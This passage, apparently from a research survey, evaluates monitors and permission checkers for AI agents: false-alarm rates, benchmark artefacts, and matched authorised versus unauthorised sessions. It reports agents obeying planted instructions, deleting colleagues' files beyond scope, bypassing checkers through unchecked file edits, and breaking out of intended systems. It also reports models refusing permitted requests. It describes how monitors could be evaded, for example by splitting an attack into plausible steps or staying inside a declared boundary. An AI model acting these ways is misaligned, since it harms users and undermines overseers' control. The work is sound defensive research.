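The 8.1% is the share of harmful sessions in a larger StepShield test set. Felicia and colleagues call it conservative because other benchmarks report higher failure rates, but those benchmarks are designed to provoke failures. The estimates for OpenAI's coding agents in the previous section were at most 1 in 5,000. If 1 session in 10,000 is an attack, a company that runs 10,000 sessions a day would get about 556 false alarms and one true alarm a day from the judge.

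A better model reduces the problem. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge, recall fell to 88%, but only one clean session in 108 raised an alarm. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, about 1 alarm in 106 would be correct. However, one false alarm in 108 sessions is compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from 0.02% to 5%, so the share of correct alarms could be anywhere from 1 in 570 to 1 in 4.

These false-positive rates are also higher than a company should expect across all its work, because every clean session in this test has the same kind of task as a harmful one and so is hard to tell apart from it.

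The 847 rules describe suspicious patterns, not strict necessary conditions for an attack, so their results don't measure how well precondition signals work. The rules missed 15 of the 108 harmful sessions, whereas an alarm on a true necessary condition would have missed none. The results show that a long list of patterns can raise as many false alarms as a precondition signal without its guarantee of catching every attack.

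### Why the rules fired before the harm

Felicia and colleagues also recorded when each monitor first raised an alarm. Their early intervention rate is the share of detected harmful sessions in which the first alarm comes at the first harmful step or within three steps after it. The judge scored 89%. The rules scored 23%, about the same as the 24% expected from alarms at random times.

On average, the rules fired about five steps before the harm began. Violations typically start six or seven steps into a session, around the middle, so the average alarm came at about the second step. The rules check every step against 847 patterns and match the text of a command regardless of its purpose. A pattern soon matches, because ordinary coding includes many commands that look suspicious out of context, such as those that read environment variables, change file permissions or install packages.

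This also makes the rules' 86% recall misleading. The rules fired on 77.8% of clean sessions, so they would probably have fired on a similar share of the harmful sessions even without the violations. The violations may account for only about eight of the 86 percentage points.

A precondition signal should fire before the harm, for example when an agent has read an access token but not yet sent it anywhere. The early intervention rate counts every alarm before the first harmful step as false, and StepShield's guidelines required annotators to mark ambiguous steps as benign. A perfect precondition signal could therefore score close to zero. But the 847 rules can't be defended this way, because they fired almost as often when no harm followed.

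### Why the cascade did worse than its own judge

The cascade missed more attacks than the judge alone and raised eight times as many false alarms. The rules gave each step a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score was 0.80 or higher, or 0.40 or lower, the cascade used the rules' verdict. Only the steps in between, about 26% of the total, went to the judge.

The rules could therefore flag a session as harmful on their own. The judge alone flagged 6 clean sessions and the cascade flagged 48, so at least 42 of the cascade's false alarms probably came from the rules. The rules could also clear a step that the judge would have flagged. The cascade missed 26 harmful sessions, while the judge alone missed 5.

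A first stage that can only clear cases, as described earlier, would have avoided the rules' false alarms. If any rule match had sent the whole session to the judge, at most 6 clean sessions would have raised an alarm, and the monitor would have caught between 88 and 93 of the 108 harmful ones. But the judge would still have had to read 78% of the clean sessions. The actual cascade cut the cost of judging by 74% only because it let unreliable rules decide most steps.

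### Tests that favour the rules

The ranking of the monitors varies even within StepShield. On a set of 1,278 paired sessions, the rules flagged 18.6% of clean sessions and the judge flagged 36.4%. The judge's recall was 62%, so its likelihood ratio was 1.7, a tenth of its value on the 216 held-out sessions. Felicia and colleagues point out that the clean sessions came from the same templates used to develop the rules, which would make the rules less likely to flag them. They also call the sessions artificially hard for the judge, but they give no reason, so this claim is less convincing.

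Rules also detect some kinds of fraud better. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) tests monitors for agents that spend money. A language-model judge caught 26% of the fraud and flagged 13.3% of legitimate activity, while pattern rules caught 20% and flagged no legitimate activity. According to the paper, neither is preferable without a cost model. If fraud is rare, though, the rules look better, because an alarm from the judge only doubles the odds of fraud. The judge did worst when an agent's stated intention contradicted its payment, catching 5% of these cases while the rules caught 19%. The judge could see only the agent's reasoning, not the payment.

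Adding a judge to a set of rules can also make false alarms more common. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) checks single actions against 170 rules before an agent carries them out. Adding a judge raised the false-positive rate from 2.3% to 9.0%. An increase was almost inevitable, because the system consults the judge when the rules give an uncertain verdict and then keeps the more severe of the two verdicts, so the judge can add alarms but not remove them. Yang also patched the rules before the larger of the system's two tests, so the results may overstate how well the rules work.

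Judges also outperformed rules in a test of agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. In *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026), a rule-based scanner caught 35% of 404 malicious skills and flagged 18.1% of 502 benign ones. On skills collected from real use, the rules had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, of 0.26. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.47 on its own and 0.68 when it also received structured evidence about how each skill deviated from what it should do. Mechanical checks may therefore help more by supplying a judge with facts than by making the decision for it.

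### AUROC and the eleven evaluations

In most published tests of agent monitors, attacks make up a far larger share of sessions than a company would see. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read records of agents' actions. In test sets that contained both normal and anomalous sessions, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the total. No evaluation varied that share, six did not test on a second benchmark or source, and only one tested attackers who adapt to the detector.

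Four of the eleven reported a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, such as AUROC, which only measures ranking. AUROC doesn't depend on the attack rate either, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms when attacks are rare. The simple classifier described earlier had an AUROC of 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate its precision was only 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each true one.

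Detectors with similar AUROC can differ greatly in precision. Abbasi and colleagues also trained a neural network that uses the order of the tool calls. Its AUROC was 0.936, only slightly higher than the simple classifier's, but its precision at the same attack rate was 23.8%, three times as high. It caught somewhat fewer attacks (68.2% instead of 77.1%) but flagged far fewer benign sessions (4.5% instead of 19.2%). AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that flag half of all benign sessions. When attacks are rare, only the strictest thresholds are useful, and they contribute little to the average.

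### The effect of hard negatives on precision

A monitor's false-positive rate is an average over the benign sessions it sees. If a share h of them are hard negatives, then

f = (1 − h) × f(ordinary) + h × f(hard)

The simple classifier's rate was 38.7% on hard negatives and 11.8% on the other group, which gives the overall rate of 19.2% when hard negatives make up 27% of the test set.

The mix matters even more for a selective detector. Take a hypothetical malice detector that catches 80% of attacks and flags 0.1% of ordinary sessions and 10% of hard negatives. If 1 session in 10,000 is an attack:

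| Share of hard negatives | False-positive rate | Precision | False alarms from hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | 7.4% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.20% | 3.9% | 50% |
| 5% | 0.60% | 1.3% | 84% |
| 20% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 96% |

If one benign session in a hundred is a hard negative, precision falls by nearly half. Once hard negatives reach 5% of benign sessions, making the detector better at ordinary sessions hardly helps, because most of the remaining false alarms come from work that resembles an attack. The share of hard negatives depends on the company's work, as does how often a step occurs in benign sessions.

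The wrong kind of benign data can make a detector look much too good, even without deliberate hard negatives. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested detectors that look for planted instructions in the text returned by an agent's tools. One of them, ProtectAI v2, flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of e-mails, but it flagged 30.1% of harmless tool results in the AgentDojo benchmark and 66.9% in τ-bench, another agent benchmark. It would have stopped 69.1% of AgentDojo's benign tasks. The flagged results contained no instructions, and a typical one was a password confirmation.

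The detectors' false-positive rates on tool results ranged from 0% to over 90%. Detectors that did well on one agent benchmark usually did well on the other, so a test on realistic tool results helps predict performance on similar benchmarks, unlike a test on web pages. A low false-positive rate alone does not show that a detector works, because a detector that never fires also has a low rate.

### New tools and new benchmarks

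A trained detector can also fail when its environment changes. Abbasi and colleagues trained their detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic sessions with 103 tools, then hid some of the tool names during testing to simulate a company introducing new tools. When about half of the tool calls involved unknown tools, the classifier that used tool names no longer outperformed a simpler one that ignored the names.

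When all the tools were unknown, the classifier flagged 65.7% of benign sessions, up from 19.2%, and the neural network flagged 73.7%, up from 4.5%. The training data contained no unknown tools, so the detectors' responses to them were essentially arbitrary. Hiding some tool names at random during training kept the neural network's false-positive rate between 5% and 7%. A company that skips this step could have most of its sessions flagged soon after it gives its agents a new set of tools.

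Performance fell further on a different benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues tested the AgentDrift detectors on 2,686 recorded sessions from AgentDojo, and all of them performed at about chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The same types of detector reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo.

One likely reason is that they had learned how each benchmark was made. In AgentDrift's training data, the text "2026" appears in 74% of benign sessions but only 5% of attacked ones, and many other traces of the templates separate the two groups just as arbitrarily. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs had an AUROC of 0.999. In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases appear in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the benign ones. Searching for those phrases gives nearly perfect results on the benchmark, but a real attacker can write different ones.

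### A released judge on both benchmarks

AlignmentCheck, the released prompt used to have a language model judge whether an agent is still serving its user, did transfer. Abbasi and colleagues did not train it on either benchmark, and with Llama 3.3 70B its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930. The prompt omits tool outputs, so the model never reads the attacker's planted text.

Its yes-or-no verdicts were less useful, because most of its alarms would still be false at a 2% attack rate. Replacing Llama with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gave mixed results:

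| Model behind AlignmentCheck | Benchmark | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

On AgentDojo, the stronger model more than tripled the precision, although with only 392 benign sessions the true figure could be from 20% to 59%. On AgentDrift, it raised more false alarms than the weaker model. Over a quarter of AgentDrift's benign test sessions are hard negatives, which may explain part of the difference between the benchmarks. The comparison between models is also not entirely fair, because a Llama model wrote AgentDrift's sessions, which may affect how well Llama judges them. If 1 session in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1 alarm in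 430 would be true, even with the best result in the table.

The AgentDojo results may also overstate how well AlignmentCheck works, because Meta, which released it, had evaluated its prompt on that benchmark. But judging actions also produced fewer alerts on failed attacks than searching for suspicious text. Of 4,987 AgentDojo sessions in which an attack failed, AlignmentCheck flagged 21.2% with Llama and 6.3% with Claude. The word-counting classifier flagged 30.8%, even after training on AgentDojo. A company that wants an alarm only when an agent obeys a planted instruction would avoid many unnecessary alerts by monitoring what the agent does.

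### Predicting harm before it happens

*PreAct-Bench* is harder for a monitor because each unethical session ends just before the first openly unethical step. The monitor has to predict from harmless-looking preparations whether one will follow. In one example, a university official makes changes to admission criteria that each seem proper but together favour applicants linked to particular staff.

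Language models wrote the sessions in pairs, one ethical and one not, with the same task. At the benchmark's assumed base rate of 8%, the results for several models were:

| Model | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 13.9% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 31.8% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 44.5% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, without reasoning | 26.8% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning | 52.3% | 87.8% |
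| GPT-5.4 | 30.8% | 100% |

No model met the benchmark's standard of missing at most a quarter of cases with at least 70% precision. Gemma missed the fewest, but about two in three of its alarms would be false. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms and missed almost a third of the cases. Its precision might not stay perfect at a lower base rate, because the benchmark has at most 1,000 ethical sessions, too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 0.3%. At that rate, and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only about 1 alarm in 44 would be true.

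The paper concludes from lower F1 scores that models do worse at this task when they reason before answering. For Qwen3-8B, however, reasoning nearly doubled precision but led to more missed cases. That could be a good tradeoff when attacks are rare and each alarm goes to a person. For the larger Qwen model, reasoning almost doubled the miss rate without improving precision.

People did well on the same sessions, with an average F1 of 0.907, so the preparations do contain clues. In the cases they missed, the reasoning models most often erred by trusting any procedure that looked official and by judging each step separately. An attacker could exploit both errors by spreading an attack over several steps, each with a plausible excuse.

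### Judges in long sessions

Sessions have at most 20 steps in StepShield and at most 10 in PreAct-Bench. The real coding sessions collected by Zhu and colleagues had a median of 25 tool calls and a mean of 101. Judges may do much worse on these longer sessions.

In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this with a task in which an agent reads a user's e-mails, works out how much the user owes to friends and pays them. They lengthened the sessions by inserting irrelevant e-mail and file searches, until the longest exceeded 50,000 tokens (the fragments of words that language models read). They then added violations in which the agent either paid an address that differed from a friend's by one letter or split a large prohibited payment into three smaller ones. Each harmful session had a benign counterpart without the violation.

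Seven Claude models from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 generations rated how suspicious each session was, from 1 to 5. In sessions longer than 30,000 tokens, the standard judge gave benign sessions higher average scores than malicious ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference between the two averages had shrunk almost to zero by 50,000 tokens. A stricter threshold is unlikely to help such a judge, because it would discard true alarms at about the same rate as false ones.

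The researchers divided the work between two models. One read the whole session and wrote a neutral list of relevant facts, such as who received each payment and how much. The other judged only that list. In most of the longest sessions, malicious cases then scored at least 1.5 points higher on average than benign ones. The list also reduced refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5 had refused to assess 80% to 100% of the sessions with split payments, apparently because it mistook the question for a request to help launder money.

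Part of this gain may have come from the fact-finding model's separate instructions for each of the four kinds of violation, since the standard judge had only a general prompt. Neutral wording also sometimes made a violation look innocent to the second model. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the harder cases. The newest models in the test are about a year old, so current ones may handle length better.

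StepShield gives weak evidence of the same problem. When its judge read every earlier step instead of only the last five, the judge's early intervention rate on the paired sessions fell from 59% to 55%.

Longer sessions don't reduce the recall of a precondition signal in this way, because a rule finds a read of the credentials file as easily in 1,000 steps as in 10. The signal could also direct a judge to the relevant part of a long session. The standard judge in *Paranoid Monitors* had no such signal, and its prompt even defined reading sensitive information as never suspicious and limited concern to cases where the agent shares or misuses it.

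### What synthetic sessions can and cannot measure

Synthetic sessions allow fair comparisons between monitors. Designers can run every monitor on the same sessions and pair each harmful session with a clean one that has the same task, and they know exactly where the harm begins. Real incidents are too rare for this, and companies seldom release records of them. StepShield's comparison of the cascade with its own judge, for example, would have been difficult with real attacks.

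These benchmarks are less reliable for predicting a monitor's recall against real attacks. A model told to misbehave at step 7 may do so more obviously than an agent that slips into misconduct or hides it. PreAct-Bench reports that its unethical sessions contained telltale phrases, such as "presented as", that had to be edited out. StepShield's harmful sessions also came from a model told to misbehave, and the paper acknowledges that they are tidier than real logs. Such clues would help a judge on the benchmark but would be missing when it monitors real agents.

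No synthetic benchmark can measure the base rate of attacks, because its designers choose how many to include. Nor can it measure how often benign sessions meet a necessary condition for an attack, since that depends on what a company's agents normally do. StepShield's held-out test also has too few benign sessions to show that a monitor's false-positive rate is below 1 in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 benign sessions without a false alarm, nearly 300 times as many as the test contains.

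A company with many agents can measure that rate on its own traffic without labelling anything. When attacks are rare, nearly every alarm is false, so the share of sessions that raise an alarm is a close estimate of f. If at most 1 session in 5,000 is an attack, the estimate is too high by at most 0.02 percentage points. The company still needs synthetic attacks to measure recall, because missed attacks raise no alarms.

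## Telling an attack from authorised work that looks the same

An alarm can score well on a mixed set of sessions just by recognising a type of work. If attacks usually involve administrator rights and ordinary sessions usually don't, an alarm on administrator rights will look informative, even though it can't distinguish an intruder from an administrator. Several experiments test that harder distinction by keeping the action the same and changing only whether the agent had permission.

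### Alarms on matched sessions

In August 2026, a developer who sells monitoring for agents published results on a set of sessions in which each harmful session was matched with a benign one. The developer was responding to AISI's incident report and quoted its explanation that cyber evaluations are hard to monitor in real time because permitted and unauthorised behaviour can both involve attacking computers.

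The developer's monitor stopped 50.0% of the harmful sessions and 48.8% of the benign ones. Each of its rules matched a single action, such as writing to a system folder, using sudo (the Unix command for acting as an administrator) or changing a file that makes a program start automatically. The rule for privilege escalation fired on 33 harmful sessions and 33 benign ones.

The likelihood ratio is 1.02 for the whole monitor and exactly 1 for the privilege rule, so an analyst reading flagged sessions would find about as many attacks as one reading sessions at random. Because the two counts of 33 are small, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.7, but the alarm would be nearly worthless anywhere in that range.

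The developer then demoted the single-action rules, so one match no longer stopped a session. The monitor now stopped 9.1% of harmful sessions and 4.7% of benign ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.9. This is a real improvement by Axelsson's check for a new detector, because randomly ignoring the old monitor's alarms until 4.7% of benign sessions raised one would have caught only 4.8% of harmful ones. But the new monitor misses ten in eleven harmful sessions, and at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only about 1 alarm in 5,200 would be true.

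A likelihood ratio of 1 on matched sessions doesn't mean that a rule is uninformative across all of a company's work. Suppose that a share s of benign sessions resemble the matched ones, that the rule never fires on the rest, and that all attacks resemble the matched harmful sessions. Then

overall likelihood ratio = matched likelihood ratio / s

If 1% of a company's benign sessions involve administration, a rule with a matched ratio of 1 has an overall ratio of 100, entirely because it picks out administrative sessions. The rule therefore adds no information in a second stage that examines only those sessions. The developer's rules would also make a poor first stage, because they missed half of the harmful sessions.

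Adding up weak evidence didn't help either. To try to catch attackers who spread their work over several sessions, the developer carried suspicion over from one session to the next, but this multiplied false alarms on benign work by 2.2 to 5.4. The developer also looked for a property of a session that would show when to trust a noisy rule. The best of 14 candidates had an AUROC of 0.570, barely better than chance, and was tested on only 40 sessions.

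The developer based another rule on the break-in at Hugging Face, where an agent had passed commands through datasets that it wrote and later read back. The rule fires when an agent computes with something it has just written. It fired on every authorised data pipeline the developer tried, because a pipeline normally cleans data, saves the result and reads it back to check it. The incident showed that one attack had included this step, but the developer could not tell from it how many authorised sessions also do.

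These results come from one developer with a commercial interest in the subject, who admits that the paper reporting them gives two different sets of figures for the main comparison. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. Deliberate exaggeration is less likely, because most of the findings count against the developer's own product. Larger studies with other monitors have also found likelihood ratios near 1.

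### When influence looks like an attack

Some monitors look for prompt injection by comparing how much the user's request and outside text each influenced an action. They estimate this by removing each in turn. If the outside text had more influence, the action looks like an attack.

Authorised work can depend on outside text, just as an attack does. If a user asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving an account number, the agent has to look it up, and the transfer then depends on what the banking tool returns. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built 24 cases in which the action stayed the same and only the source of one such value changed. Moving the value from the user's request to a tool result made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases, with both scoring models they used. On average, this moved the score further than a real violation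 did, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice. A threshold that avoided every false alarm missed most of the unauthorised actions.

Ahad and colleagues also tested AttriGuard, which checks whether the agent would still make a tool call if outside text had less control over it. If so, the call passes automatically, and if not, it goes to a later review. AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones (a likelihood ratio of 0.77), though the difference could be due to chance.

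Most of the unauthorised actions that got through did so at the first stage, which is supposed to clear authorised work. It automatically passed 57.5% of unauthorised actions and 29.2% of authorised ones. By these figures, the later review blocked about 85% of the unauthorised actions that reached it and 67% of the authorised ones.

AttriGuard may still prevent harm. When planted text contradicted the user, it cut the share of live runs that ended in the unauthorised outcome from 24.3% to 2.9%. The 24 matched cases were artificial, and the researchers supplied the unauthorised actions instead of letting an agent choose them. These cases are good evidence of what the score responds to, but weaker evidence of how often AttriGuard would be wrong in use.

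### Identical evidence

Sometimes no monitor could tell an attack from authorised work, because the evidence it receives is the same whether or not the agent has permission. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with agents that decide for themselves whether to act, but a separate monitor with the same information would face the same limit.

SudoBench has 135 pairs of scenarios. In both scenarios of one pair, a user asks the agent to read a memo and complete its action items, and the memo asks for a client's contact list by e-mail. The agent should comply in the scenario where a verified colleague wrote the memo, and refuse in the one where the author is an outsider whose identity the system could not verify. A model passes a pair only if it gets both scenarios right.

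Without any information about the author, the two halves are identical to the model. If it acts with probability p, its chance of passing is

p × (1 − p)

which is never more than 25%. The ten models averaged 5.8%, because they usually did the same thing both times. In 55% of pairs they carried out both requests.

When the system labelled each document with its author and listed what the user was allowed to do, the average pass rate rose to 49%. Blocking every unauthorised call would have raised it only to 63%, because the models failed to carry out 37% of the permitted requests. When the models gave a reason, they most often said the data was sensitive. Refusing on that basis is the same mistake as treating a token read as a theft, because an attacker and the head of personnel both want the personnel files.

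The models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may refuse less. But a better model won't help if it never receives the information it needs. Siu and colleagues examined the code of four related open-source systems for running agents and found that none gave the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of what the user is allowed to do.

### AmPermBench

Commercial coding agents now have permission checkers, which approve or block an action before it runs. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested Claude Code's checker on requests that leave it partly unclear what the user has authorised. The benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete stored files or code repository branches. A request may name its target exactly ("cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a") or refer loosely to "the stale jobs"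 in a range of tickets. Some requests concern test systems, and others production systems that customers or colleagues rely on.

For every request, an answer key lists what the agent may change and what it must leave alone. An agent that deletes a colleague's old files along with the user's own has gone out of scope, even though it uses the same command for both. A language model applied the answer key to each action, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44.

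The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. The checker examined 160 of them, of which 91 were unsafe and 69 were safe. It blocked 27 of the unsafe actions (30%) and 22 of the safe ones (32%), which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.93. Ji and colleagues caution that these rates aren't comparable with the much lower error rates Anthropic measured on real traffic, because AmPermBench deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

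The checker seems to have responded to how dangerous an action looked. When actions moved from test systems to production, it blocked 25% of unsafe actions, up from 12%, but also 35% of safe ones, up from 9%. It was also more likely to let through a precise deletion of one wrong branch than a command with many targets. How dangerous an action looks doesn't determine whether it is authorised. A user may have asked for a production restart, and deleting a single branch is a violation if the branch belongs to someone else.

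The other 93 actions bypassed the checker because Claude Code lets agents edit files inside the project without a check. For instance, when the usual command for cancelling a job was missing, the agent sometimes edited the file that listed the jobs. Of the 93 edits, 51 were unsafe. An alarm on the cancel command would have missed them, just as an alarm on one credentials file misses a token in an environment variable.

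### Rules that nobody had written down

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extended this test to three products: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Each agent ran the 128 AmPermBench tasks and 244 prompt-injection cases from AgentDojo. All the out-of-scope actions came from AmPermBench.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked | Likelihood ratio |
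|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 1.3 |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 0.7 |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 0.7 |

None of the ratios differs significantly from 1. Like the results of Ji and colleagues, this suggests that language models judge permission poorly, but Yang and colleagues found that the information needed for a correct decision was usually unavailable. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that the agent broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool output. For example, a request might ask the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets, while the rule that the files had to be the user's own appeared only in the answer key.

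This changes what the benchmark measures. Ji and colleagues describe their labels as a mechanical application of each request's constraints, but for these 132 actions the request left out the deciding constraint, so the checker was marked against a rule it had never received. The actions were not harmless, since someone whose colleague's agent deleted their files would still be right to complain. But the failure began with the incomplete request.

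Using a stronger model as the checker did not reliably help. Yang and colleagues sent the recorded actions to a stronger model from the same company. Misses rose from 77 to 82 for Codex and from 25 to 26 for Qwen Code. They fell from 10 to 1 for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused all 197 requests that reached the checker's second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. False blocks on the authorised actions from the prompt-injection cases rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

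More context about the targets did not, on its own, help the checkers catch more out-of-scope actions. In a common test with nine models, they missed 58% of these actions with their usual input, 62% when they also received tool outputs, and 59% when they received each target's owner and status as well. False blocks fell from 25% to 16%. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague isn't enough to determine whether the agent may delete it if nobody has said that colleagues' files are off limits.

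### Stating the scope

Yang and colleagues next added one sentence to each request that stated the permitted environment, owner and software component. For example, the agent could delete only files in the development environment that belonged to Alex and to the authentication component. The sentence did not list the files. The checkers then judged the same recorded actions again:

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
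|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The number of misses in the original condition differs slightly from the earlier table because the checkers don't always judge the same action the same way. Three rounds on the same 24 Claude Code actions gave 13, 10 and 16 misses.

Both kinds of error fell because the checkers had received new information. A new threshold could not have lowered both. The likelihood ratios rose from about 0.8 to roughly 25 to 50. These estimates are rough, since a false-block rate of 2% is a single action for Claude Code and for Qwen Code. If 1 in 10,000 actions were an attack, such a checker would still be right in only about one of every 200 to 400 alarms. Its precision should be higher in ordinary use, because most honest actions are easier to recognise than the ones in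 this test.

Context began to help once the scope was clear. In the common test, stating the scope cut misses from 58% to 9%, adding tool outputs cut them to 2%, and adding the targets' attributes cut them to 1%. Tool outputs helped most with cancelled jobs, because a cancel command contains only a job number and the owner's name may appear only in the output of an earlier command. With the scope stated, adding tool outputs cut misses in these cases from 60% to 4%.

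The checkers in Claude Code and Qwen Code don't read tool outputs, which protects them from planted text. The scope experiment did not measure this benefit. A company could give the checker the owner and status and still keep most of that protection by taking both from its own records.

A checker can also detect that an action lacks permission and still approve it. Codex's checker rates both how well an action is authorised and how risky it is. In one run where the scope was stated, it gave 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of the 16 approvals, its explanation mentioned that the action was small or reversible. Approving such actions may be sensible when a user's wishes are unclear, but it defeats the purpose of an explicit limit.

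Stating the scope had its biggest effect on the agents. With the added sentence, none of the three attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 runs of the AmPermBench tasks, whereas 91 of 384 runs with the original requests had ended with out-of-scope changes. The share of tasks that ended exactly as the answer key required rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. For mistakes of this kind, telling the agent what it may do is better than catching the mistake afterwards.

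Yang and colleagues took the scope statements from the answer key, so the experiment shows the best case. Real users would forget some limits and get others wrong. Eight statements covered all 128 tasks, which suggests that a company could write a few rules and reuse them, but nobody in the study had to discover those rules or keep them up to date. The study also had no attacker who tried to work around them.

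### Why declaring the permitted tools failed

The developer with the matched sessions had also tried giving the monitor an accurate list of the tools the agent was allowed to use, with almost the opposite result. The monitor's false-positive rate fell from 41.7% to zero, but its miss rate rose from 25.9% to 100%. All 54 harmful sessions used only permitted tools.

A declaration sets a boundary, and an alarm on crossing it can detect only harm that lies outside. Recall is therefore zero if every harmful action lies inside, however well the monitor works, and 100% if they all lie outside and the monitor reads the boundary correctly. Yang and colleagues counted an action as harmful because it broke the rules that their statements then spelled out, so all of their cases lay outside, while the developer's all lay inside. The choice of cases decided much of both results, so they don't contradict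 each other.

The two declarations also differed in what they limited. A list of tools is usually too coarse to separate harm from honest work. An agent that deploys an application needs a shell and a network connection, and a thief needs nothing else. A limit on targets is finer, because it can separate two uses of the same delete command. The table extends this to other kinds of declaration, with illustrative examples:

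| What the user declares | Harm that crosses the boundary | Harm that stays inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools the agent may use | An agent hired to correct spelling opens a shell | An agent steals a token with the shell it needs for a deployment |
| Which objects it may change | An agent deletes a colleague's files | An agent corrupts the user's own files |
| Where it may send data | An agent posts a token to an unknown server | An agent copies data to an attacker's account at the approved cloud provider |
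| Whose instructions it may follow | An agent obeys a memo from an outsider | An agent obeys a harmful memo from a verified colleague |

Declared targets are therefore most useful against overeager and mistaken agents, because these have no reason to stay inside a boundary they don't know about or have misread. These agents caused most of the real incidents described earlier. An attacker who knows the boundary can look for ways to do harm inside it. Limits on where data can go and on whose instructions count make that harder, because an outsider usually has to get data out or instructions in.

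The developer's replays of known incidents fit this account. In reconstructions of three break-ins by Anthropic's models, the monitor stopped none of the harmful steps when it had no declared boundary, and between 67% and 83% when it had one. Those agents had left the systems they were supposed to attack. In a reconstruction of the Hugging Face break-in, the monitor stopped 13 of 16 steps with or without a declared boundary, because it caught them with other rules about data flow. The developer wrote both the reconstructions and the detectors, so the percentages are weak evidence of performance on new incidents. In AISI's challenge, the agents had open internet access by design, so going online crossed no boundary.

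A declaration should therefore add a reason to raise an alarm without removing the others. Once the tools were on the list, the developer's monitor had no basis left for flagging anything done with them. A company could instead use a declared tool list to allow a routine use of sudo, for example, and still have a judge examine where the data went.

### Separating use from misuse

Some false alarms occur because the monitor misapplies its own rule, which is a simpler cause than missing permission. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested rules such as "permanently deletes data" and "reads credential material" on 2,643 synthetic tool calls. The calls included lookalikes, such as a dry run, a file moved to the trash, and a delete command quoted in a note. Most of the models tested were decision models, which return a probability for each rule without writing text.

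A model called Jev 1.14 caught 89.3% of the hazards when given a one-sentence definition of each rule. Its false-positive rate was 2.5% per rule, but it checked every action against 23 rules and so interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. When Beno added examples of what each rule did and did not cover, the model caught 98.2% of the hazards and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions. With the examples, all 23 models in the comparison caught more hazards, and false positives fell for 21 of them. The strongest models did as well when general descriptions replaced the names of commands in the examples, so they had probably learned what each rule covered rather than just matching words.

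Beno's company sells a product of this kind, and language models wrote both the test cases and the examples. The results also cover only whether a step took place, not whether it was authorised. Clearer rules remove alarms raised when the step never happened, but authorised work that includes the step will still trigger alarms until someone specifies what work is authorised.

In *Back to Basics*, the instructions to a language-model judge cover harmless use of administrator rights under the heading "Do not infer malicious intent from necessary privilege use." In the example given there, the user wants a program that inspects a protected database of system policies. The system refuses an ordinary read, so the agent uses the administrator tool it has been given. The judge should give this a low suspicion score.

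The instructions limit this excuse to tasks that explicitly require the protected object, and to administrator tools that the agent already has. The excuse does not cover an agent that creates new privilege rules, gives access to another account, keeps extra privileges for later or uses its rights for something unrelated. The developer's privilege rule made none of these distinctions, so it fired equally on both halves of the matched pairs. Granting new privileges is probably much rarer in honest work than using existing ones, so it should be better evidence of an attack. However, an attacker who already has the necessary rights can avoid granting new ones.

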